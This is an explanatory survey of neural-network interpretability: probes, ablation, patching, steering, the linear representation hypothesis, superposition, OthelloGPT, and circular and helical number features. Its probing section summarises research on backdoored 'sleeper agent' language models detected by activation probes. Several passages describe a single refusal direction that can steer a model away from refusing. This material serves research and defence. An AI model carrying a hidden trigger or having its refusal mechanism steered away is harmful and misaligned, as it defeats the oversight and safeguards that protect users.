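# Feature directions, circuits and natural-language concepts: three ways to describe what neural networks compute

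## What a description of a network's computation has to capture

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what trained neural networks learn and how they turn inputs into outputs. Researchers describe the inside of a network in three ways. They identify directions in a space of numbers, where one direction corresponds to a property such as "this text is in French". They identify circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that together carry out a task. They also use ordinary words, such as when they write that a network represents "France" or has a "plan". The network itself contains only numbers, and each of these descriptions is a claim about what those numbers do.

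### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which returns a positive number unchanged and returns zero for a negative one. In a worked example from Stanford University's *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5 receives the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The sum is 0.87, which ReLU would return unchanged.

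A layer is a group of units that work in parallel, and its outputs are the inputs to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input. An activation is the vector, or list of numbers, that the network computes at one layer for one input position, so it changes with the input.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If h is the residual stream before the layer, then, following the account that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give in their survey of the field, the layer computes

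h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Since each part only adds, the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have written so far. Researchers can therefore ask how much any one part contributed. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers can largely absorb into the neighbouring weights.)

Attention moves information between positions. An attention module contains several heads, and each head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The head scores one position against another by taking the dot product of the first position's query and the second's key, then dividing by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the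 values, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix and adds it to the stream. An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies ReLU or a similar function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

### Complete numbers without an explanation

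Anyone who has the weights can compute all of this exactly. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) agreed that the weights and elementary operations describe a network completely, but said that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They attributed this to a lack of compression. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, although the game can be played in 255,168 ways. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. They reported that networks that classify ImageNet photographs could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 free parameters, and that even the compressed versions were meaningless to humans.

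Lillicrap and Kording suspected that such networks may have no short description, because the world they learn about is full of peculiarities (balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns tend to hold them). This argument applies more to the facts a network stores than to the procedure for looking them up, which could be simple even if there are many facts. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some description should be shorter than a list of all weights and activity values, though a satisfying one is not guaranteed. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) suggests testing, in the spirit of the physicist Richard Feynman, whether a person can say something about the network's behaviour without simulating it in detail.

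Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compared describing a network's computation to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. In this analogy, the network's parameters correspond to the program binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the computer's memory. A neuron, or a direction in activation space, corresponds to a variable. A line of code such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who does not know what x and y stand for. A reverse engineer has no variable names, and must work out how to divide the memory into variables and then what each one stands for.

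Olah argued that nobody can understand a network by going through its inputs one by one, because the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with its dimension. Activations pose the same problem. People can still understand large programs, because a program is a finite text and they can think about its variables separately. He concluded that splitting activations into separately understandable pieces is arguably the central task. He expected the result to be long, because a network with hundreds of billions of parameters should be at least as hard to reverse engineer as a large, complicated program.

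Lillicrap and Kording set a demanding standard for any such description. They wrote that a useful intermediate language would let engineers write a powerful network directly, without training it. Engineers can already do this for very small networks.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs, each 0 or 1, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No single weighted sum computes it. For any function of the form ua + vb + c, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), whereas XOR requires totals of 0 and 2. Course notes from Columbia University therefore use XOR to illustrate the power of a hidden layer, a layer between input and output. Cinar and Gaussier (2017), in lecture slides that draw on the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, present a version with two ReLU units:

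h1 = ReLU(a + b)

h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

The activation of the hidden layer is the vector (h1, h2).

| a | b | h1 | h2 | Output | Reading along (0, 1) | Reading along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Reading an activation along a direction means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The direction (0, 1) gives h2, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1 (AND). The direction (1, −1) gives h1 − h2, which is 1 when at least one input is 1 (OR).

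As a circuit, the network has two paths from the inputs to the output. The path through h1 excites the output with weight 1 when any input is on. Because h2 has a bias of −1, the path through it is active only when both inputs are on, and it then inhibits the output with weight −2. In words, the network outputs 1 if at least one input is on, but not both.

That sentence describes OR minus AND, but another description fits the same weights just as well. For all four input pairs, h1 equals a + b, the number of active inputs, so the network can also be described as counting the active inputs and subtracting twice AND. Both descriptions fit because h1 − 2·h2 equals (h1 − h2) − h2.

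Many other properties can be read from the hidden layer. If a property is 0 when no input is on, p when one is on and q when both are, the direction (p, q − 2p) gives its value exactly. The only information about the inputs that the hidden layer loses is which one is on when just one is, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activation.

The three vocabularies have different origins. Barez and colleagues trace distributed representations to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed how a network can spread a concept over many units and Hinton showed that networks can learn to do so. Olah uses the term to mean that independent aspects of a word, such as whether it is singular or plural, lie along different directions. The general claim that networks represent properties as directions is now called the linear representation hypothesis. The idea of circuits comes from attempts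 to read a network as a program. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes Rumelhart and colleagues' 1986 paper on backpropagation, the standard training method, as arguably the earliest such study, because it labelled the rules that individual neurons and weights encoded. Olah and colleagues turned the idea into a research programme called "Circuits" in 2020. The use of natural-language concepts comes from concept-based explanation, which often starts with a concept that a person can name and looks for it in the activations. Kim and colleagues did this in 2018 with concept activation vectors.

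### Probes, ablation, patching and steering

Researchers who build a network by hand know in advance how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017) sought the same advantage in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, where they tested neuroscience data-analysis methods on a classical microprocessor, which engineers understand at every level. However, *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* points out that people who already know the answer may credit a method with finding it when they partly relied on their own knowledge. Nobody has this knowledge of a large language model, and the evidence about how one works comes mostly from four tools.

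A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation and the researcher fits w and b to labelled examples. In the XOR network, a least-squares probe for AND finds exactly the direction (0, 1). High accuracy can mislead, because a probe may detect another property that correlates with the target, and a flexible probe can fit noise. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a control in which researchers train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task.

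Ablation removes something from an activation, for example by setting a unit to zero or to its average value. Setting h2 to zero changes the XOR network's outputs from 0, 1, 1, 0 to 0, 1, 1, 2. Researchers can also remove a direction. In *amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021, they replace h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, where w is the probe's direction, and measure how the network's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues caution that this can affect other concepts too. In the XOR network, for example, removing the OR direction (1, −1) from the activation (1, 0) leaves (0.5, 0.5), which raises the reading for AND from 0 to 0.5 on an input where AND is false.

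In patching, researchers run the network on one input and replace some of its internal values with those from a run on another input. The effect of the patched part is the difference M(normal run) − M(patched run), where M is a number computed from the output, such as the score of the correct answer. Mueller and colleagues call this the indirect effect, a term from causal statistics. Suppose the XOR network runs on (1, 1) and patching sets h1 to 1, its value on (1, 0). The output falls from 0 to −1. If patching also sets h2 to its value on (1, 0), the output becomes 1, the correct output for (1, 0).

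Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a vector and α sets the strength. The vector may be a probe's direction or the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. The direction used to read a property from an activation can differ from the direction needed to write it. In a small example, adding (0, 1) to the activation (1, 0) to try to switch AND on gives (1, 1) and an output of −1, which the network never produces on a real input. Reaching (2, 1), the true activation for two active inputs, requires adding (1, 1) instead.

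### Readable, used, and the right unit

Researchers use these tools to support three claims that are easy to confuse: that a property can be decoded from an activation, that the network uses the property, and that the property is the right unit for describing the computation.

A probe can read a quantity from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose the XOR network had a third hidden unit, h3 = ReLU(a), whose weight in the output was 0. A probe could read the input a from the hidden layer without error, but ablating h3 would not change the output. Trained networks can contain leftovers like this, according to Barez and colleagues. A probe can still be good enough to detect bad behaviour without showing how the model computes it. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. They took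 the difference between average activations on paired prompts that answered yes and no to a question such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. The resulting direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99% (100% is perfect separation, 50% is chance), although the prompts used to find it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Their explanation was that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would separate them.

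Showing that a network uses information requires an intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* with refusal, a language model's tendency to turn down harmful requests. If the activations at a layer predict whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable there. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, intervening at that layer affects refusal under the conditions of the test. This does not show that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of attack prompt. If ablating a component leaves a behaviour unchanged, the component may still contribute to it, because redundant pathways can preserve the behaviour.

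Even a successful intervention may not settle which units of description are correct. Suppose a researcher wants to remove AND from the XOR network's activation, which is (2, 1) on the input (1, 1). If the units are the count and AND, the removal should leave the count at 2. This changes the activation to (2, 0), and the network outputs 2, as "count minus twice AND" predicts. If the units are OR and AND, the removal should leave OR at 1. This changes the activation to (1, 0), and the network outputs 1, as "OR minus AND" predicts. Each description passes its own test because each test uses a different edit to remove AND. Joshi and colleagues use the term *equivalence class* for hypotheses that the available interactions with a model cannot tell apart. Researchers who train XOR networks instead of building them also find many competing explanations.

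ReLU acts on h1 and h2 separately, and Olah expected this property of activation functions to make features more likely to line up with single neurons, much as programs tend to store things in bytes because processors operate on bytes. That favours the count and AND, each of which has its own unit, but OR minus AND is closer to how people would define XOR. Olah's definitions of a feature do not settle which description is right. Defining a feature as a property that people can articulate excludes features that humans do not understand, while defining it as any function of the input admits arbitrary mixtures, including every direction (p, q − 2p) above. He preferred to define features as the independent units into which a representation can be decomposed, but the XOR activation can be decomposed either way.

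A transformer has more candidates: single neurons, attention heads, whole layer outputs, subspaces of several dimensions, and directions that line up with no neuron. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in the residual stream can steer a model towards or away from refusing. Barez and colleagues accept this result but note that the model may also contain unidentified structures relevant to refusal, such as low-dimensional surfaces.

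## Concepts as directions in activation space

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found is one instance of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that how far an activation extends along a property's direction measures how strongly the property is present. The idea is older than transformers. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that a language model's word vectors obey a rough arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The hypothesis became popular after *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gave it a modern formulation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

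### Versions of the hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues divided the claim into two properties. Decomposability means that researchers can describe an activation through features that make sense one at a time. Linearity means that each feature has its own direction W, and that the activation is a sum of these directions, weighted by the strengths x of the features:

h = x1·W1 + x2·W2 + x3·W3 + …

Only this last step has to be linear, and the strengths may depend on the text in a complicated way. Elhage and colleagues expected networks to work like this because they mostly compute weighted sums, and a neuron in the next layer can pick a feature out of such a sum in one step. A feature stored in some other format would usually take more than one layer to recover.

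According to Lee and colleagues, Smith in 2024 distinguished two versions of the claim that networks represent features as directions. The strong version holds that all features a network uses are linear directions, while the weak version holds that at least some are. Many examples support the weak version, but several counterexamples refute the strong one. For instance, some language models represent the days of the week in a circle.

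Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that "linear" itself has at least three meanings:

- Shared subspace: "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and all similar differences point the same way.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept from an activation.
- Intervention: adding a vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

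### How the causal inner product connects reading and steering

Park and colleagues proved that the three meanings are connected in the last layer of a language model. Let h be the activation there, and let u(y) be the vector that the final matrix holds for the token y. The model's score for y is the dot product h·u(y). Since softmax turns scores into probabilities, the preference for one word over another is

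log( P(queen) / P(king) ) = h · (u(queen) − u(king))

If all such pairs differ along one common direction r, the right-hand side is a positive multiple of h·r, so r is also a linear probe for gender.

Steering needs a second vector, s. Adding s to h should raise "queen" relative to "king" without changing, for instance, "King" relative to "king". So s must have a positive dot product with r and a zero dot product with the reading direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender, as capitalisation can. (Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable.) Suppose a two-dimensional model has reading directions (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for capitalisation. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises both readings by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender reading by 1 and leaves the capitalisation reading unchanged.

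An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and the ordinary dot product is one example. A causal inner product puts causally separable concepts at right angles. It replaces a·b with a·Mb, where M is a suitable matrix. In the example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) makes the inner product of the two reading directions zero. It also turns the reading direction (1, 0) into the steering vector (1, −1), so the same matrix relates all three meanings.

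The inner product has to be chosen separately because training does not determine it. Multiplying every u(y) by an invertible matrix and h by its inverse transpose leaves every output the same but can change the angles between the u(y). For a real model, Park and colleagues took M to be the inverse of the covariance matrix of u(y) over the whole vocabulary. They justified this by assuming that separable concepts are uncorrelated across randomly chosen words, so that knowing a word is French does little to help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. More than one matrix is consistent with this assumption, and they had no principle for choosing among them.

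Researchers tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, a language model from Meta. For each concept, they averaged the vector differences between paired words, leaving one pair out, and checked whether that pair's difference pointed in the same direction as the average. For 26 of the concepts, the left-out pairs aligned with the average much more closely than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The researchers also gave the model the words "Long live the", for which its most probable next word was "king". Adding a small multiple of the gender vector to the model's activations changed the most probable word to "Queen", and adding three times as much removed "king" from the top five.

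The proofs cover only the last layer, because they assume that no computation comes between the activation and the vectors u(y). Park and colleagues wrote that they did not address intermediate layers. But experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in those layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six properties, including refusal and truthfulness, in which probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. They treat the reason for this as an open problem.

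### More features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has to represent many more properties than that. Superposition is a way around this limit. For example, three features in a plane can have unit vectors 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activation with that feature's vector and apply ReLU.

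| Features that are on | Three readouts | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature on, ReLU removes the interference and the output is exactly right. With two on, the output for each is half its true value. With all three on, the vectors cancel, so the activation is the same as when none are on.

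Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely each feature is on. If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others, the three-way arrangement has an average squared error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving two features perpendicular axes and guessing the third has an error of p − p². The two errors are equal at p = 1/3. At p = 0.01, the three-way arrangement has an error of about 0.00015, compared with 0.0099 for the alternative, because two features are rarely on at once.

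Elhage and colleagues trained small networks of this form, with outputs ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and saw the same trade-off. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data gave each of the two most important features its own axis and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it stored all five as vectors arranged in a pentagon. A version without ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) examines the same model with equally important features and describes a partial phase, in which vectors already overlap but the network still leaves out some features. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks.

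*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives bounds on the number of dimensions d a layer needs to hold m features when at most k are active at once. If the features must be stored linearly but any method may recover them, d needs to grow only like k·log(m/k). If linear probes must recover them, d must grow at least like (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and k²·log m is enough. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But with linear probes, doubling the number of features active at once roughly quadruples the dimensions required. Linear storage and linear readout are therefore separate claims, though researchers had often treated them as one.

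Garg and colleagues also showed that feature directions don't need to be nearly perpendicular to each other, as long as the probe for each feature is nearly perpendicular to the vectors that store the others. In the two-dimensional example above, the reading directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are not perpendicular, and neither are the steering vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1). But each steering vector is perpendicular to the other concept's reading direction, so it doesn't change that concept's reading.

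Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly at right angles. The cosine between two of them averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. This weakens the evidence for the hypothesis that comes from finding concepts nearly orthogonal. Park and colleagues had reported that most of their 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, and a follow-up found similar patterns for hierarchies such as mammals within animals. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats the follow-up's analysis with invented categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and obtains the same geometry. Random output vectors from an untrained model also produce it. Words for joy were unrelated to the sadness direction, although opposites should have negative readings. The inverse covariance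 matrix partly explains these results because it spreads the vocabulary vectors as far apart as possible.

The objection is correct about right angles. It does not affect the test on held-out word pairs, which used random pairs as a baseline, or the rise of "queen" under steering. The finding that steering left other concepts unchanged is weaker evidence than it seemed, because steering along most directions would leave most concepts unchanged.

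### The Othello network

Whether a representation looks linear can depend on what the researcher looks for. The standard example involves Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, to continue sequences of moves with legal ones. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board, but they could recover the state of the board from its activations with non-linear probes. Linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the representation was non-linear.

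In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) returned to the same network but labeled each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours") instead of black or white.

| Method | Lowest accuracy over the layers | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, black / white / empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe, black / white / empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
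| Linear probe, mine / yours / empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 33.9% | 37% |
| Always guessing the most frequent state of the square | 61.8% | 61.8% |

Anyone who knows the move number can convert between the two sets of labels, because black is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even moves. Colour is therefore the exclusive or of ownership and move parity, which a probe with a hidden layer can compute but a linear probe cannot. Li and colleagues measured correctly, but they probed for colour, which takes one more step to compute from the ownership feature in the activations. Elhage and colleagues had already remarked that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

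In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

### From probes to steering

An accuracy of 99% is impressive only if the probe could not have reached it by itself. The last two rows of the table provide baselines for checking this. The probe on an untrained network is right about one time in three, which is chance for three answers, so the probe did not work out the board from the raw moves. Compared with the guess, which is a more demanding baseline, the black-and-white probe at the first reading point had learned almost nothing.

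These baselines do not detect a probe that picks up a correlated property. Park and colleagues gave an example in which the French texts in a collection are mostly about men, so a probe for French would partly measure gender. Their own directions should avoid this problem because they come from word pairs that differ in only one concept. To check this, they applied the gender direction to French and Spanish passages from Wikipedia, and it did not distinguish the two languages.

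Steering tests whether the network uses the direction. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" vector for one square to the residual stream at every layer, and compared the network's moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10. The more elaborate non-linear edit of Li and colleagues left 0.12, and adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc left 0.02. These are among the clearest steering results, but the network probably also uses some shortcut, because late in the game it often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board.

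Steering large language models towards a style or an attitude is much less dependable. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied steering on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The steering vector was the average difference between activations for answers that show a behaviour and answers that do not. Tan and colleagues had found in 2024 that this method works well in Llama 2-7B-Chat for some of the behaviours and not at all for others. Even where the average effect is positive, steering can have no effect on a particular question or push the answer the wrong way. Strong steering also degrades the text.

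Braun found that steering is more reliable when the individual differences averaged to make the vector point in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations lie far apart along that vector. He concluded that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations are consistent with that explanation, but badly matched question pairs that differ in several respects at once could also produce them. He also derived vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. These vectors pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well, so successful steering does not show that a vector is the only direction for a behaviour.

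### Can anything refute it?

Lee and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis, as it stands, can't be judged true or false. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. The weak form says only that some features are represented linearly, so its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as a feature that isn't one of them. Lee and colleagues propose that every claim name a model, a layer, a feature and a set of inputs. The feature counts as linearly represented in that layer if some linear probe has an average error below a fixed tolerance on those inputs. They treat whether the model uses the representation as a separate claim, which they test by intervention.

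Their survey gives several cases where changing one of the four items changed the answer. Word vectors from GloVe, an early method, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. In the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, Merullo and colleagues found linear structure for relations whose terms often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, but none for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. Studies can also use the same name for different concepts. "Gender" means pairs like "king" and "queen" in one study and assumptions about nurses in another. OthelloGPT also fits this pattern, because the hypothesis fails there for "black" but holds for "mine".

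The drawback of this proposal is that a hypothesis about one feature at one layer, although falsifiable, predicts nothing about other features. Researchers use the general hypothesis mainly to justify applying linear tools to features that nobody has tested. Lee and colleagues object to this practice, and they list as an open question why some combinations are linear and others are not.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about a representation should not depend on the coordinates used to write it down, so it has to state which changes of coordinates count as harmless. (A group action is a family of such reversible changes.) A steering vector and a probe are both lists of d numbers, but they behave differently when the coordinates change. Suppose that both are (1, 1), and that someone doubles the first coordinate of every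 activation. The steering vector becomes (2, 1), while the probe has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings as before. Their dot product is still 2, but the cosine between them has fallen from 1 to 0.8. Whether a probe and a steering vector "point the same way" therefore depends on the coordinates as well as the model.

For this reason, Yao and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a family of claims. Some are about differences between activations, while others are about probes, sums of many features, or subspaces, and evidence for one claim need not support another. Their example is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues added their vector to activations at its original length, and elsewhere removed everything along the vector's line. The vector's length matters only for the first edit. Both edits worked, and both served as evidence for a single direction. Yao and colleagues consider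 both operations valid and object only that the change in the meaning of "direction" went unstated.

The architecture sometimes determines which changes to a model's activations leave its output the same. In a standard attention head, multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves every attention score unchanged. Angles between query vectors can therefore change without changing what the model computes. This transformation does not affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to doubt angles there. Linear properties may be more robust than angles. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

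In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) come closest to replying in defence of a general hypothesis. They assume that every activation of a model is a sum, with positive weights, of at most K directions from one fixed dictionary, and work out what follows. If the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the dictionary is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that still reproduces every activation must use at least twice as many entries on some inputs. Similarly, a person who always sees a tree beside a pavement might invent one word for the pair, but would then need to add a correction to describe a tree standing alone.

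Different imperfect attempts to find the dictionary should therefore recover the same most common entries. Peng and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the entries in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in every one of the five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their entries. With principal component analysis, a standard method that does not assume sparsity, the overlap was usually zero and never more than 15%.

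These predictions could have failed, which answers part of the complaint about falsifiability. The evidence comes from two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector and do not generate text. Every dictionary also came from a method that looks for sparse sums, so the method may account for some of the agreement. And a match between two dictionaries does not show that the sum accounts for the whole activation, which the postulate requires.

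## Features that are curves or surfaces, not single directions

The days of the week repeat, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is, which a circle can show but a straight line can't. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent the days and months in order around circles. Other studies have since found spirals, rippling curves and codes that depend on a vector's length.

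### Days on a circle

A circle and a pair of unrelated features both take up two dimensions, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for features that are two-dimensional in their own right, which they call irreducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the coordinates splits it into two statistically independent parts, as might happen with the latitude and longitude of places. It is also reducible if its parts are never active together, such as separate directions for different dog breeds. A circle can't be split in either way, because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other.

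To find such features, researchers took the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped entries that point in similar directions, and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on a score for irreducibility. The researchers did not know why they found so few other interpretable groups.

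For a causal test, the researchers used prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8, so having the circle isn't enough to do the task. At the word for the day, the researchers moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as patching the whole layer. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the point's angle.

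If the seven days are spaced 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart on such a circle, starting with Monday at 0, then "three days later" is a rotation by about 154 degrees. The circle can be described with two signed coordinates, x and y, or with seven detectors, one per day. Each detector takes the dot product with its own day's vector, subtracts 0.7 and applies ReLU.

| Point | Angle | x, y | Detectors that are on |
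|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1, 0 | Monday 0.3 |
| Halfway to Tuesday | 25.7° | 0.90, 0.43 | Monday 0.2, Tuesday 0.2 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62, 0.78 | Tuesday 0.3 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90, 0.43 | Thursday 0.3 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90, −0.43 | Friday 0.3 |

With coordinates, one rule covers every day:

new x = −0.90x − 0.43y

new y = 0.43x − 0.90y

Applying this rotation to Friday gives (1, 0), which is Monday. With detectors, the same step takes seven connections, each passing one detector's reading to the detector three places later. But each detector has an obvious name, while x alone has the same value for Thursday and Friday.

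### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines a straight coordinate that grows with the number and circles that repeat after different periods. The models add numbers with the Clock algorithm, which adds their angles on the circles. On a circle of period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 lies at 216 degrees and 8 at 288. These add up to 504 degrees, the same angle as 144 degrees, which is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. On a circle of period 100, the same sum lands at 14, but 13 and 14 are only 3.6 degrees apart, whereas on a circle of period 2 they are opposite each other.

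A model could also add numbers along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjectured that the circles make addition more accurate. Preliminary results suggested that GPT-J would do considerably worse with the line, because its linear representation of numbers is noisy.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, then converting 14 to February. A model with a circle of months could instead rotate it to get the answer. Llama combines the two inputs at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. The researchers found the circle at the word for the month, but could not reliably find one at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

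They tested this account by patching a low-dimensional part of the activation between tasks. When they copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from the question about August into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers with extra hundreds, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, and it never gave a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but they produced different numbers after patching.

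The addition itself uses circles of periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues fitted directions for these circles on addition prompts alone, then used them to steer answers about days, months and hours. To do so, they had to make the edit about ten times as large as the original signal. They also traced the sum to 28 MLP neurons in layer 18. Ablating these neurons cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the others in that layer's MLP left it at 86%. Ablating only the two neurons for odd and even made the model more likely to give a neighbouring answer.

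By editing the circle at the word for the day, Engels and colleagues showed that later layers read the day from it, but not how those layers do the sum. The rotation in the worked example is one possible algorithm, but Llama-3.1-8B does not use it for this task. Feucht and colleagues do not assume that other models work the same way.

### Counting characters to break a line

Much text on the internet has lines of fixed width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to compute how many characters the line already holds, although its input contains only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this on prose rewrapped to widths of 15 to 150 characters.

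When the researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and they needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation. A linear probe also predicted the count very well after the first layer (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect), but that accuracy doesn't show that the count is represented by a single direction. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts far enough apart, and 150 perpendicular directions would take up too much space, so the curve is a compromise between the two.

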